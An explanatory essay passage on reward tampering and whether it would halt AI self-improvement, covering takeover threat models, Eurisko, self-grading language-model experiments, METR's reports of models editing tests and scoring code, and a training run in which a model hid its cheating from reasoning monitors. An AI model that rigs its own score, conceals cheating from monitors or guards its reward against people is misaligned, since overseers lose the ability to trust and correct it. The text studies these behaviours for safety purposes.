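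For the patient agent, REST is false until the risk becomes very small. Cutting h again, from 0.0001 to one in a million, raises the value of its future from 5,000 to about 9,900. Eliminating the remaining risk would add only about 100 more. Any agent that discounts the future eventually reaches a point where further protection adds very little value.

How capable the agent becomes before then depends on the threats it faces. Installing a backup power supply might take no more intelligence than it already has, but outwitting people who want to regain control of the machine could take much more.

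### From guarding the reward to taking over

Bostrom argued in 2014 that a wireheaded system would spend resources on guarding its reward. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) cites him for an extreme case in which an agent that took over the world and neutralized every intelligent threat (in practice, people) could give itself the maximum reward for the rest of its lifetime.

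Cohen, Hutter and Osborne set out the assumptions behind this kind of argument in their 2022 article in *AI Magazine*. Cohen explains them in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. He imagines a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, showing how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to an AI as its reward. The AI's past experience fits two hypotheses equally well: that its reward is the number on the box, or that its reward is the number the camera sees. It can test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The argument that this ends badly has six assumptions:

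1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It doesn't start out thinking that the box hypothesis is far more plausible than the camera hypothesis.
4. Testing the hypotheses costs it little.
5. It has a wide enough range of actions that some way of taking over the world probably exists.
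6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in any game that it is possible to win.

If the first four assumptions hold, the agent runs the test and learns that its reward depends on the number the camera records. Its best plan is to make sure nothing ever interferes with that number. Cohen thinks it would devote all available resources to this, even building defenses against comets. It would cut the chance of losing its reward over the next million years from one in a million to one in ten million if it could, because nothing in its design discourages it from using energy. People need some of that energy to grow food, and if the last two assumptions also hold, they would probably lose the contest for it.

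Cohen accepts that some of the assumptions can fail, and he has designed an agent that violates the second. The third fails for a chess program, because "I am rewarded for winning" is a much simpler hypothesis than one involving a computer on Earth that evaluates the game. An interviewer suggested teaching the AI to reject the camera hypothesis by covering the camera during training and marking those rewards as false. Cohen replied that the mark would also be a physical signal, so the AI could conclude that its reward is whatever the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button that marks it as false. He thought developers might be able to make the camera hypothesis so complicated that the AI would ignore it, and wanted researchers to look into this.

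An interviewer also pointed out that powerful groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed. Cohen agreed that a takeover is very hard. The idea of using other AIs as guards didn't reassure him, because a promise of maximum reward forever could win over guards that also seek reward.

The objection closest to Bach's joke was that an AI should start by changing a line of its own code, since that must be easier than taking over the world. Cohen answered that it would have to do both. An AI that only set its reward to the maximum in memory would expect people to notice and shut it down, perhaps the next day, so it would get little reward in the long run. Like the earlier argument for delaying tampering, this answer assumes that the AI plans over a long horizon and faces a real risk of discovery.

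According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, an AI planning a takeover might do its ordinary work only to avoid suspicion, because that work would earn so little reward compared with what it could get after the takeover. Cohen doubts that a moderately advanced AI would attempt anything short of a takeover, since people would switch it off. Marklund and colleagues likewise find that simple or random behavior is safe under the same conditions in which they prove that highly capable AIs cause catastrophe.

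Cohen partly agrees with REST. He says that once an AI is almost certain of receiving the maximum reward forever, trying anything new, such as breaking apart its own computer, becomes less attractive. Redesigning its own mind would presumably be a similar risk. On this account, the AI might well stop improving itself, but only after it had taken over the world.

### Agents with short horizons

In a 2020 paper, Cohen and his coauthors designed an agent that would have no reason to seek power in the outside world. Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its text and types in rewards. It tries to maximize reward only for the current episode. The episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps get a reward of 0. BoMAI can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then it has received all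 the reward it tries to maximize. It might still manipulate the operator into giving it high rewards, but it would have no reason to protect them afterward.

A time limit would be less secure without the sealed room. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen warned that an AI trying to maximize its reward over the next hour might break the clock that ends the hour. The limit's safety would then depend on how long it takes to break a clock rather than to conquer the world.

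A short horizon removes the agent's motive to guard its reward, but the agent can still become more capable. BoMAI learns from all its previous episodes, even though it cares only about the current one. Cohen and colleagues prove that it eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor if the true environment is among those it considers. No real computer could run BoMAI, but in ordinary training, too, what a system learns can be independent of how far ahead it cares.

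### Forging a sense of safety

An agent willing to hack its reward might also falsify its beliefs about its own safety. In the 2019 discussion of Manheim's safety-valve thesis, Wei Dai argued that a superintelligent AI that had hacked its reward would try to protect it, perhaps by taking over the universe. Another commenter replied that the AI could much more easily hack its own expectations so that it predicted a 100% chance of survival.

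Dai answered that it is easy to build an AI that wouldn't do this, because the AI can use its current expectations to decide whether to change them. The patient agent with a 1% risk per step expects a total reward of 99. If it made itself believe that the risk was zero, it would expect 10,000, but the risk would still be 1%. The agent knows this when it decides, so it gains nothing from the change. Forging the reward is different, because the agent correctly predicts that it will receive the forged rewards.

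Cohen gave much the same answer when an interviewer asked whether an AI could erase its memories of low rewards. He said he knew of no model of the world that fit the AI's experience and in which erasing them would bring it more reward.

The commenter then suggested that an AI might do it by accident. Suppose a robot gets reward for the number of blue pixels its camera records, and doesn't realize it is part of the world it is studying. It notices that its reward closely follows a number in a certain program, so it changes the program to return an enormous number, unaware that the program is its own code. From then on, everything looks equally good to it, and it has no reason to care about the rest of the world. Dai's answer doesn't prevent this, because the robot never understood that it was changing its own judgment. Nobody in the discussion described a case where an agent would do so on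 purpose.

An agent that breaks its own ability to plan would stop acting, but it might leave other agents behind. In the earlier example, an AI builds a second AI before gaining the ability to modify itself, and the goal is to run as much current as possible through one of the first AI's wires. If the first AI then burned out its circuits, the second would retrieve them from the trash and devote every resource it could get to protecting and powering them.

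### Death in AIXI

An agent whose planning still works might also rest because it doesn't know it is in danger. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) shows how AIXI could come to believe it is safe. Some of the programs AIXI considers fit its history but produce no further output, so its probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying, where dying means making no more observations and taking no more actions.

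"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" proves that AIXI becomes more and more confident that it will survive, however dangerous its environment really is. Only its own death could be evidence of the danger, and it can't learn from that. Suppose it initially gives equal weight to a world with a 1% chance of death at each step and to a safe world that is otherwise identical. Each step it survives multiplies the odds of the dangerous world by 0.99, so after 1,000 steps they are about 1 to 23,000. Only about one in 23,000 such agents would live that long in the dangerous world, but a survivor would see almost no reason to protect itself.

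This confidence covers only the actions the agent actually takes. An agent that always walks away from a cliff never gets evidence about jumping, so it may continue to believe that jumping would kill it. A wireheaded AIXI could therefore believe its routine is safe and still expect people to shut it down if it revealed what it had done.

Whether the agent tries to survive depends on the scale its designers choose for the reward. Subtracting 1 from every reward normally doesn't change which course of action is best. But death is worth 0 to this kind of agent, and that value stays the same when the rewards shift. Death is therefore the worst possible outcome if rewards run from 0 to 1, and the best if they run from −1 to 0. An agent that earns 0.7 per step will avoid certain death, but after the subtraction it earns −0.3 per step and will kill itself as soon as it can. Martin and colleagues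 prove this for a version of AIXI that knows its true environment.

On the shifted scale, REST could hold even for a very patient agent. The highest reward it could forge is 0, the same as the value of death, so it would lose nothing if someone switched it off. It would want to avoid going back to work at −0.3 per step, but dying would also prevent that.

Martin and colleagues tentatively propose using this as a safeguard against an intelligence explosion. A suicidal agent would destroy itself once it was able to, instead of improving itself until it became superintelligent. Other proposed tripwires require designers to specify a condition that the agent must not violate, and a sufficiently intelligent agent might find a way around it. This one needs no such condition. Martin and colleagues acknowledge, however, that a suicidal agent would be dangerous too, and that giving it a relatively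 safe way to destroy itself is a significant design challenge. It would be a motivational defeater in Chalmers's sense, but designers would have to build it in, because the same agent tries to stay alive when rewards are on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

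## Experiments with learning systems that could reach their own score

Programs have had chances to change their own scores since at least the early 1980s, and some did so. None of them reasons like AIXI, and whether any of them sought reward as such is a separate question. But their records provide evidence about whether programs that could cheat did so instead of improving, or did both.

### Eurisko's self-promoting rule

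Eurisko, the program that Lenat sometimes found idle in the morning, used heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "if an operation has often been useful, try a more general version of it". It could apply these rules to mathematics, circuit design or a naval war game, and also to one another. Every concept and rule had a number called its Worth, up to a maximum of about 1,000. In the war game, according to the journalist George Johnson, energy guns began with a Worth of 500, but ships could easily be armored against them, and Eurisko eventually lowered the figure to 100. The program also recorded the creator of each concept. At first this was always Lenat, but increasingly it was one of the heuristics.

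A rule could therefore gain by getting its name into the records, as the self-crediting rule mentioned earlier did. *EURISKO*, Lenat's 1983 account of the program, calls this rule H59. It was one of the first heuristics Eurisko produced, and its Worth quickly rose almost to the maximum because it listed itself as a discoverer of every highly rated conjecture. Lenat examined it "quite excitedly" before he saw why its Worth was so high.

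Lenat found this kind of cheating particularly hard to prevent because Eurisko's rules had full access to its code, including any safeguard he might add. So he eventually protected a small "meta-level" of code from the rest of the program.

H59 was more of a parasite than a wirehead, because it could get credit only while other rules kept producing conjectures that Eurisko rated highly. Eurisko kept producing new rules, including rules about how to make rules. In one case it generalized a heuristic by replacing "and" with "or" in its conditions for use. The new version's conditions were met much more often, but it was never any more useful. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. Two of these became permanent, one in a modified form. Lenat doesn't give the order of events, though, so much of this progress may have come after he dealt with H59.

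Eurisko supports the skeptic's position on ACCESS. One of its first new rules inflated its own score while the program was still bad at improving its own code. Lenat had stored Eurisko's control procedure in a form the program could edit, hoping it would make meaningful changes, but its changes always caused bugs. It occasionally improved other parts of its code, but many of its edits there were useless or harmful. Eurisko cheated early because cheating took only a small change to a record, whereas improving the control procedure required an understanding of programming that it lacked.

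Another of Eurisko's rules came closer to ending its self-improvement altogether. Under this rule, all heuristics made by the machine were terrible and Eurisko should eliminate them. Luckily, the rule was one of the first that Eurisko eliminated. This suggests that a program that can rewrite itself may stop improving because of a simple error, even without getting a high score.

### Models that grade their own work

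Africa and Ting tested the effect of a corrupted score more directly by letting language models set their own reward. They used two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing a news article in one sentence. They trained the models under three conditions.

| Condition | What the model writes | What sets its reward |
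|---|---|---|
| Control | An answer | An external score |
| Honest | An answer, then a grade for it | An external score |
| Selfgrade | An answer, then a grade for it | The model's own grade |

Each training run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. The Honest and Selfgrade conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them should come from the model's control over its reward and not from the act of grading.

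Africa and Ting first proved that an ideal agent would cheat in such a setting. Suppose honest work earns at most r per round, with r below 1, while cheating is always available and always earns 1. Cheating now then earns at least 1 − r more than working. An agent that works now can earn at most 1 in each later round, and an agent that cheats now can earn that too, so the agent that worked never makes up the difference, whatever the discount factor. In the earlier calculations about when to tamper, a patient agent had a reason to prepare because its first attempt might fail. Here cheating never fails and is never punished, so the proof assumes both ACCESS and COST.

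The models behaved as predicted. In the Selfgrade condition, Llama's reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the Control condition, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Cheating replaced improvement here, as the safety-valve thesis predicts. A bad summary that the model graded 0.9 received the same reinforcement as a good one with that grade, so training could not favor better summaries.

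Mistral is a partial exception, because it inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got 75% of the answers right. Africa and Ting suggest that sufficiently capable models may treat the task and the grade as additive sources of reward. That is hard to reconcile with their design, in which the Selfgrade reward was the grade alone, so a right answer earned nothing extra. It seems more likely that Mistral could already do single-digit sums and that training left the skill mostly intact. If so, cheating did not destroy this skill, but the training would not have improved it either.

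When the self-grades no longer set the reward, reward and accuracy rose and fell together again, but the models' grades were not always accurate. Africa and Ting measure inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, inflation was about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the Honest condition, so control over the reward accounts for about 0.37. The remaining 0.55 appeared without any incentive to cheat, and they call it baseline overconfidence. Some of it may come from the external score, which measures overlap with a reference summary and can therefore be low for a good summary that uses different words. For film reviews, inflation was about 0.20 in the Selfgrade condition and near zero or below in the Honest condition.

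This is Lenat's remedy again, since it puts the score where the learner can't change it. Africa and Ting warn that it may not be enough for more capable models. A model that understood how its grades affect whether people trust or deploy it might inflate those grades even if they had no effect on its reward. Africa and Ting's models were too small, and the available cheat too simple, to test this.

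### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

Unlike Llama and Mistral, which could change their grades but not their own design, self-improving coding agents can change at least part of theirs. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a practical relative of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which has to prove that its changes are improvements. Nobody had built a feasible version of that machine, and the newer system tests its changes instead. It keeps an archive of coding agents and selects some as parents in each round. The parents modify their own code to produce new agents, and the system adds some of these to the archive and discards the rest. Because changing its own code is a programming task, an agent that gets better at programming should also get better at improving itself.

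Replacing proofs with tests makes such a system practical but also allows reward hacking. A change can raise an agent's test score by making the agent better at programming or merely by gaming the test. If the system can't distinguish the two, it will use both kinds of agent as parents, and the offspring of those that game the test will inherit the trick.

The agents in *Darwin Godel Machine* can rewrite how they work, but they can't change the process that maintains the archive and selects the parents. This restriction resembles Lenat's protected code. But Lenat added his protection because a rule had cheated, while *Darwin Godel Machine* describes its restriction as one that future work might lift.

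Some other systems have gone further. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent let agents edit the procedure by which they modify themselves, and their performance has improved in several domains. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a software problem. It also covers the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. This comes close to measuring the ability to produce capable successors, which an intelligence explosion would require, but a trick that the descendants inherit could still raise the figure.

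These systems show that a program can gain extensive access to its own code and keep improving. They are weaker evidence against the skeptic than they may appear, because a program that can change its code can't necessarily change its score. A coding agent that can rewrite its tools but not its tests is in the same position as the Honest models, whose best way to get a higher reward was still to improve.

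### Models that do AI research

An intelligence explosion would depend on AI systems doing AI research, and the nonprofit METR tests how well language models do this work. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that some models changed the tests or scoring code, found the answers the grader checked against, or exploited other flaws in the setup instead of doing the work.

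The clearest figures are for OpenAI's o3. On HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, an early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs. On RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, cheating was more than 43 times as common, which implies a rate of about 30%. On one of these tasks, o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suspects the difference arose partly because o3 could read the entire scoring function on RE-Bench, which made the function easier to bypass and may have suggested the idea. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder. Either explanation fits the skeptic's expectation that a system will cheat more when the score is easier to reach or the work is harder.

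These counts are probably too low. METR compared two ways of finding cheating in runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Together they found five cases, but looking for suspiciously high scores missed two of them, and asking another model to read the transcripts missed one.

Misunderstanding the user's intention doesn't explain o3's cheating. METR showed o3 one of its own plans to cheat and asked ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Telling it not to cheat made almost no difference. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists the rates METR found for one task. With the original prompt, o3 cheated in 16 of 20 runs (80%), and when the prompt asked it to use only methods that the designer probably intended, it cheated in 19 of 20 (95%). That difference could easily be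 chance, but a useful instruction should have brought the number well below 16. When the prompt said that the work would help scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 runs.

People who attempted METR's tasks were paid more for better scores, but METR knows of only one who cheated in the same way. This comparison slightly understates how much people cheated, because they had easier ways to do it, such as starting the clock late, and a few did.

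METR's tests also had no effect on o3's training, so o3 got no reward for a high score. METR thinks the cheating is a habit o3 learned during training, when similar tricks presumably did bring it reward. The cheating is therefore a poor example of wireheading, because o3 had no reward to hold at a maximum and went on to its next task as usual.

On any one task, though, cheating did replace the work. If a laboratory asked such a model for a faster training program and accepted the forged result, it would adopt a program that was no faster. METR did not expect this to stop AI research, because the faked programs usually failed in obvious ways and because researchers can check many results objectively, for example by measuring how fast a program runs. Alignment research has fewer such measures. METR therefore thought that cheating might hold back the automation of safety research while leaving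 the automation of AI research possible. That would increase the danger from powerful AI, because it would slow safety research more than the research that makes systems powerful.

Later evidence is broader but less exact. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of reward hacking in programming, found explicit cheating by two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reviews the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. On hard tasks, agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete the work or to appear to have completed it. METR drew its examples from public reports, private company reports and its own tests, so they don't provide a rate that can be compared with o3's.

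The same METR review found that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided progress was easy to check. The most capable agents therefore cheated but also did a great deal of real work. Their cheating did not resemble the takeovers that Cohen and others fear from an agent guarding its reward. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

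### Cheating and the pace of progress

The record so far suggests that access to a score does not tend to end improvement. If it did, the effect should appear first in reinforcement learning, the stage of training at which cheating brings a model reward. But o3, again the clearest example, became considerably more capable through the kind of training that METR blames for its cheating. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares o3 with GPT-4o, another OpenAI model. The two had roughly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had one of 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

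Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a similar pattern across the industry. Three of its four measures of capability began rising faster around the time developers began using reinforcement learning more heavily. The fourth showed no acceleration, possibly because it allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Models also began using more computation per answer in the same months, so reinforcement learning may not explain all of the acceleration.

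Some of this progress may itself be cheating, since a model that games its tests looks more capable than it is. METR removes the successful cheats it detects from its capability results. *METR Time Horizons* describes its estimates of the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. METR had earlier found that this length doubled every seven months, but for models released in 2024 and 2025 it doubled about every three and a half months, which is roughly a tenfold increase in a year. Undetected cheating would have to be extensive and grow at a similar rate to produce that trend. But detection isn't getting easier, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

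Pretraining loss is harder for a model to game, because a company calculates it from the probabilities the model gives to text it has not seen, and the model takes no actions that could affect the result. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) so that developers could compare their progress and agree on safety standards. Cotra and Denain analyzed them for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

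This shows that progress hasn't stalled, but it is a poor test of the skeptic's argument. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. The loss curve could look the same even if every model had learned to forge its reward at that later stage, as long as people kept training new models to predict text. The comparison between GPT-4o and o3 is better evidence because it concerns the stage at which wireheading could occur.

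The faster fall in loss also doesn't prove that AI systems have begun to improve themselves. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of ordinary human research all at once, along with more computing power. This would explain the jump without any help from AI, and gw calls it the "null hypothesis to beat". Two broader capability indices also show no matching change. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers have suggested, only as a hypothesis, that this mismatch arises because models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

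At Anthropic, the evidence for a contribution from AI is somewhat stronger. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI had probably caused much of the acceleration in Anthropic's benchmark progress but had no decisive evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check that judgment. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's models had a similar twofold acceleration in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to explain it, and suggests that Anthropic's may come from the same large-scale reinforcement learning, adopted later. If so, Anthropic's acceleration is another case of reward training producing large gains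 despite opportunities to cheat, rather than a sign of recursive self-improvement.

### Who repairs the score

Progress has continued alongside cheating partly because people keep repairing the scores. Lenat noticed H59 because its Worth was suspiciously high, and he changed the program. METR similarly recommends that when a monitor catches a model cheating, AI developers fix the flaw in the scoring function instead of punishing the model, because punishment may only teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

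Google's safety report on its model Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), shows how an attempted fix can go wrong. A small training run, separate from any production model, put pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Over the course of the run, words related to cheating became 61% less frequent, but signs of cheating in the model's solutions increased by 26%, and the share of cheats the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who read only the model's reasoning would have thought cheating was declining. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model kept mentioning its cheats about as often as before.

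Developers sometimes notice a fault only after it has spread. MIRI recounts how OpenAI trained an AI with a reward model, a program that scores outputs, which gave higher scores to text that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The AI learned to mention them, and OpenAI then used its outputs to train new models, which picked up the habit too. The AI exploited a bad measure but didn't tamper with it, and mentioning goblins doesn't stop a model from becoming more capable. But a more serious fault in a reward could spread to later models in the same way if nobody recognized it in time.

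Africa and Ting let the Selfgrade models keep training, without repairs, on a reward the models controlled. The summarizer learned little except to give itself high grades, which supports the skeptic's view. The commercial models that cheated and still improved had developers who wanted useful products and could change the training when it produced something else, so their record doesn't show how they would have developed if left alone.

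People also do much of the rest of the work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research. Some parts of the research are becoming automated, but people still set the goals and decide whether to train another model, so o3 didn't need to want a more capable successor to get one. As long as people make these decisions, a model's lack of motivation can't stop improvement unless it also makes the model useless for research. The skeptic's argument could be tested directly only if a system chose its own training, could alter the score by which it judged the results, and had nobody to correct it.

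## Would every system stop? Rival AIs and the Fermi paradox

Even if one AI forges its reward and stops improving itself, another may continue. GENERALITY requires that every system able to carry improvement forward stops, so a single exception could defeat the skeptic's argument. Any of the many AIs on Earth could be that exception, and so could AIs built by civilizations on other planets, if any exist. Some people take the absence of any sign of such civilizations as a hint that every such system stops.

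### One willing system

Chalmers's answer to motivational defeaters in general was that one AI+ that greatly values creating better ones might be enough for an intelligence explosion. He thought an explosion may well follow if that system is the first AI+, but that if it comes later, existing AI+ systems may control it and block the path to superintelligence.

This qualification helps the skeptic only if the earlier systems would act against newcomers. A wireheaded AI that is completely inactive won't block anyone. One that guards its reward might see a more capable newcomer as a threat, but then it has to stay strong enough to deal with newcomers, which gives it a reason to keep improving.

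Chalmers raised a similar problem for the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's proposal to build an "AI Nanny", an AI+ that would prevent anyone from building further AI+ until people understood the risks better. Chalmers replied that a nanny is much harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, so by the time it was ready, a more intelligent ordinary system would probably have made it obsolete. He allowed that enormous coordination might avoid this, but a single breakaway project could still undermine it. A wireheaded AI that had stopped improving would be in a worse position than the nanny, since nobody would have designed it to block rivals. It would have to act early, while it was still the most capable system.

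The skeptic can also reply that one willing system is not enough, because its successors have to be willing too. In Chalmers's example, reaching a hundred times human intelligence takes 49 generations of 10% improvements. If each new system has a 5% chance of wireheading, the chance that none of the 49 does is only about 8%.

But a successor that wireheads doesn't necessarily end the series. Its maker still exists and still has a reason to build a better successor, so it can try again. If each attempt has a 5% chance of failing, getting through 49 generations would take about 52 attempts on average. The series ends only if a failed successor prevents the next attempt, for example by disabling its maker to protect its own reward. Human builders can also try another design after one wireheads.

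### An organization that uses AI as labor

AI may be able to improve without the kind of system Chalmers was looking for, one that wants better AIs. A company could divide the work of designing its next model into thousands of small jobs, such as writing a piece of code or running an experiment, and give each job to an AI that cares only about its reward for that job, while people make the decisions. These AIs could help build their successor without wanting it to exist.

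Reward tampering is then a problem of quality control. Suppose a company's AIs run 1,000 experiments a month, each testing a possible improvement, and 5% of the experiments without forged results find a real one. If the AIs forge no results, the company gets 50 real improvements a month. If they forge successes in 300 experiments, the other 700 still yield 35.

The company has lost 30% of its progress, but it is far from a standstill. Its larger problem is that about 90% of its 335 reported successes are false. Adopting them all might well make its models worse. If it reran each one and caught 99% of the forgeries, it would be left with 38 reported successes, 35 of them real.

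Whether improvement stalls therefore depends on how well the company can check results. Checking could become harder as the research advances. The company might also hand the checking to other reward-seeking AIs, which could forge the checks. But as long as people are in charge, GENERALITY has to be true of them as well. They want better AI for reasons such as profit and military advantage, which a forged number in a computer's memory doesn't provide.

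### From Stapledon's skullcaps to computer games

People applied the idea behind wireheading to whole civilizations long before they applied it to AI. It is one possible answer to the Fermi paradox, the tension between the many places where civilizations could have arisen and the absence of any sign of them. The paradox is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi. When colleagues reasoned that an intelligent species could colonize the galaxy in a few million years, he asked where everybody was.

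In the 1930s, about two decades before Olds and Milner's rat experiments, the science fiction writer Olaf Stapledon described civilizations collapsing because of skullcaps that stimulated the brain directly to produce illusory ecstasies. The Conversation traces the idea from Stapledon to Lem, who in 1964 connected Olds's rats with cinema, pornography and Disneyland. Lem suggested that technological civilizations might become "encysted" in virtual pleasures, which would explain why nobody sees them.

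Lem also gave encystment a motive other than pleasure. In *Summa Technologiae*, he observed that the number of scientists was doubling every ten years but the number of discoveries only every thirty. At that rate, science would soon run out of people while the amount of information it had to handle kept growing. He compared this problem to a game against nature. A civilization wins if it finds a radically new way to extract information from the world, and loses if it has to abandon most fields of research. Encystment is a draw, in which the civilization builds "a world within a world", an artificial reality that shields it from the excess information.

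In this version, the civilization survives and keeps growing, but nobody watching from space can see it. It has withdrawn without losing its motivation to improve, so it doesn't support the skeptic's argument. Another of Lem's hypotheses is closer to the skeptic's. According to Slashdot's *The Future According To Stanislaw Lem*, which summarizes a *Paris Review* article, he considered whether an easy life might reduce aliens to "universal illiteracy and idleness".

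In the 1960s, the molecular biologist Gunther Stent expected the attitudes of the beat generation to spread across the world. He cited Olds's experiments and speculated that hippies' drug use was an early stage of a civilization's wireheading. At a 1971 conference on the search for extraterrestrials, he hypothesized that civilizations turn inward, to meditation and intoxication, instead of expanding into space.

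*Runaway consumerism explains the Fermi Paradox*, by the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller (2006), suggests that most intelligent aliens get addicted to something like computer games, devote less and less to their children, and gradually die out. Evolution can't make animals seek reproductive success directly, so it makes them seek things that used to accompany it, such as tasty food and attractive mates. Technology can provide these cues without the success, and Miller argued that it gets better at this much faster than minds can evolve resistance. He called this the Great Temptation. In another version of the essay, excerpted in Histre's *Public Notes*, he compared the aliens to a rat that presses a bar to stimulate its own brain.

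But Miller did not expect everyone to give in. Personality varies and is partly heritable, so some lineages would resist for longer and pass on their self-control. He imagined their descendants inheriting the Earth and perhaps a few other planets, and eventually meeting one another. His mechanism therefore predicts a delay rather than permanent silence. If the resistant lineages needed 10,000 generations of 25 years to take over, the delay would be 250,000 years, much shorter than the few million years needed to colonize the galaxy.

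Each of these writers blamed the aliens' silence on something that worried people at the time, such as consumer culture, drugs or video games. The Conversation advises caution because an idea that keeps coming back may be a preconception rather than a conclusion from evidence.

### People who stop and machines that stop

In the latest version, the aliens' AIs wirehead, rather than the aliens themselves. It depends on different assumptions from Miller's idea and fails for different reasons, though the two are easy to confuse.

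Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline*, examine the human version in the most detail. They ask whether drugs, electrodes, brain implants and games designed by AI could bring down a civilization. They conclude that technology for stimulating the brain's reward center is "very unlikely" to cause human extinction directly. It could contribute to a collapse by lowering birth rates and increasing deaths from overdose and neglect, which could lead to extinction later. But they find it hard to imagine everybody doing the same thing at the same time. Most people don't try heroin, even though they know about it and could get it.

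Turchin and Denkenberger also doubt that wireheading explains the Fermi paradox. Like Miller, they expect natural selection to favor people who resist it, perhaps those whose minds rely more on rules about what they ought to do than on reward. They are less sure that there would be enough time for this, since the technology might spread faster than people could adapt. That is a serious worry for any one civilization, but it would explain the Fermi paradox only if it happened in almost every civilization.

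The machine version could avoid the objection from natural selection, because a civilization run by a single AI would have no population of rivals in which resistance to wireheading could spread. Turchin and Denkenberger describe an AI that acts as a world government, then suddenly wireheads and halts. The robots, medical implants and vehicles it controls also stop or begin to malfunction. Turchin and Denkenberger don't offer this scenario as an answer to the Fermi paradox. To use it as one, the skeptic has to assume that the AI halts before it has spread into space, that no survivors ever rebuild, and that the AI remains undetected. But a system that gathered energy to guard its reward might be visible from far away.

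Human minds copied into computers are an intermediate case. Turchin and Denkenberger think such minds would have better access to their own reward systems than people do, and would be likely to slip into wireheading. They could presumably edit themselves much faster than natural selection could respond. But they could also copy themselves, so a few that resisted wireheading might quickly become the majority.

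Only the machine version has much to do with an intelligence explosion. If Miller's aliens lose interest in space, it doesn't follow that a reward-seeking AI would lose interest in improving itself. The aliens might even speed up the AI's improvement. Turchin and Denkenberger expect AI to play the main role in the entertainment industry, working out what each person finds most rewarding. A population that wanted ever better entertainment would then have a reason to want ever better AI.

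### How rare the exceptions would have to be

At a conference in 1964, the Soviet astrophysicist Nikolai Kardashev estimated that a civilization like ours would need only a few thousand years to use as much energy as a star gives off, and then 20 to 100 million years to dominate its galaxy. Other experts objected that, at this pace, almost every galaxy would have its own "supercivilization" by now. Lem, who reports the exchange, concluded that either civilizations are very rare or something hinders their growth. He favored a barrier that a small fraction of civilizations get through, rather than one that stops them all.

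A small fraction may still be too many. If there are N civilizations and each has an independent chance x of escaping the barrier and becoming visible, the chance that all of them are silent is

(1 − x)^N

If 1,000 civilizations each have a 1% chance of escape, the chance that none escapes is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. A barrier that stops 99% of civilizations would leave the sky silent in only about 1 in 23,000 cases. For at least an even chance of silence, each civilization's chance of escape, x, would have to be no higher than 1 − 0.5^(1/1000), or about 0.07%.

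| Number of civilizations | Chance that all are silent if 1% escape | Highest escape rate for an even chance of silence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 6.7% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.07% |
| 1 million | Practically zero | 0.00007% |

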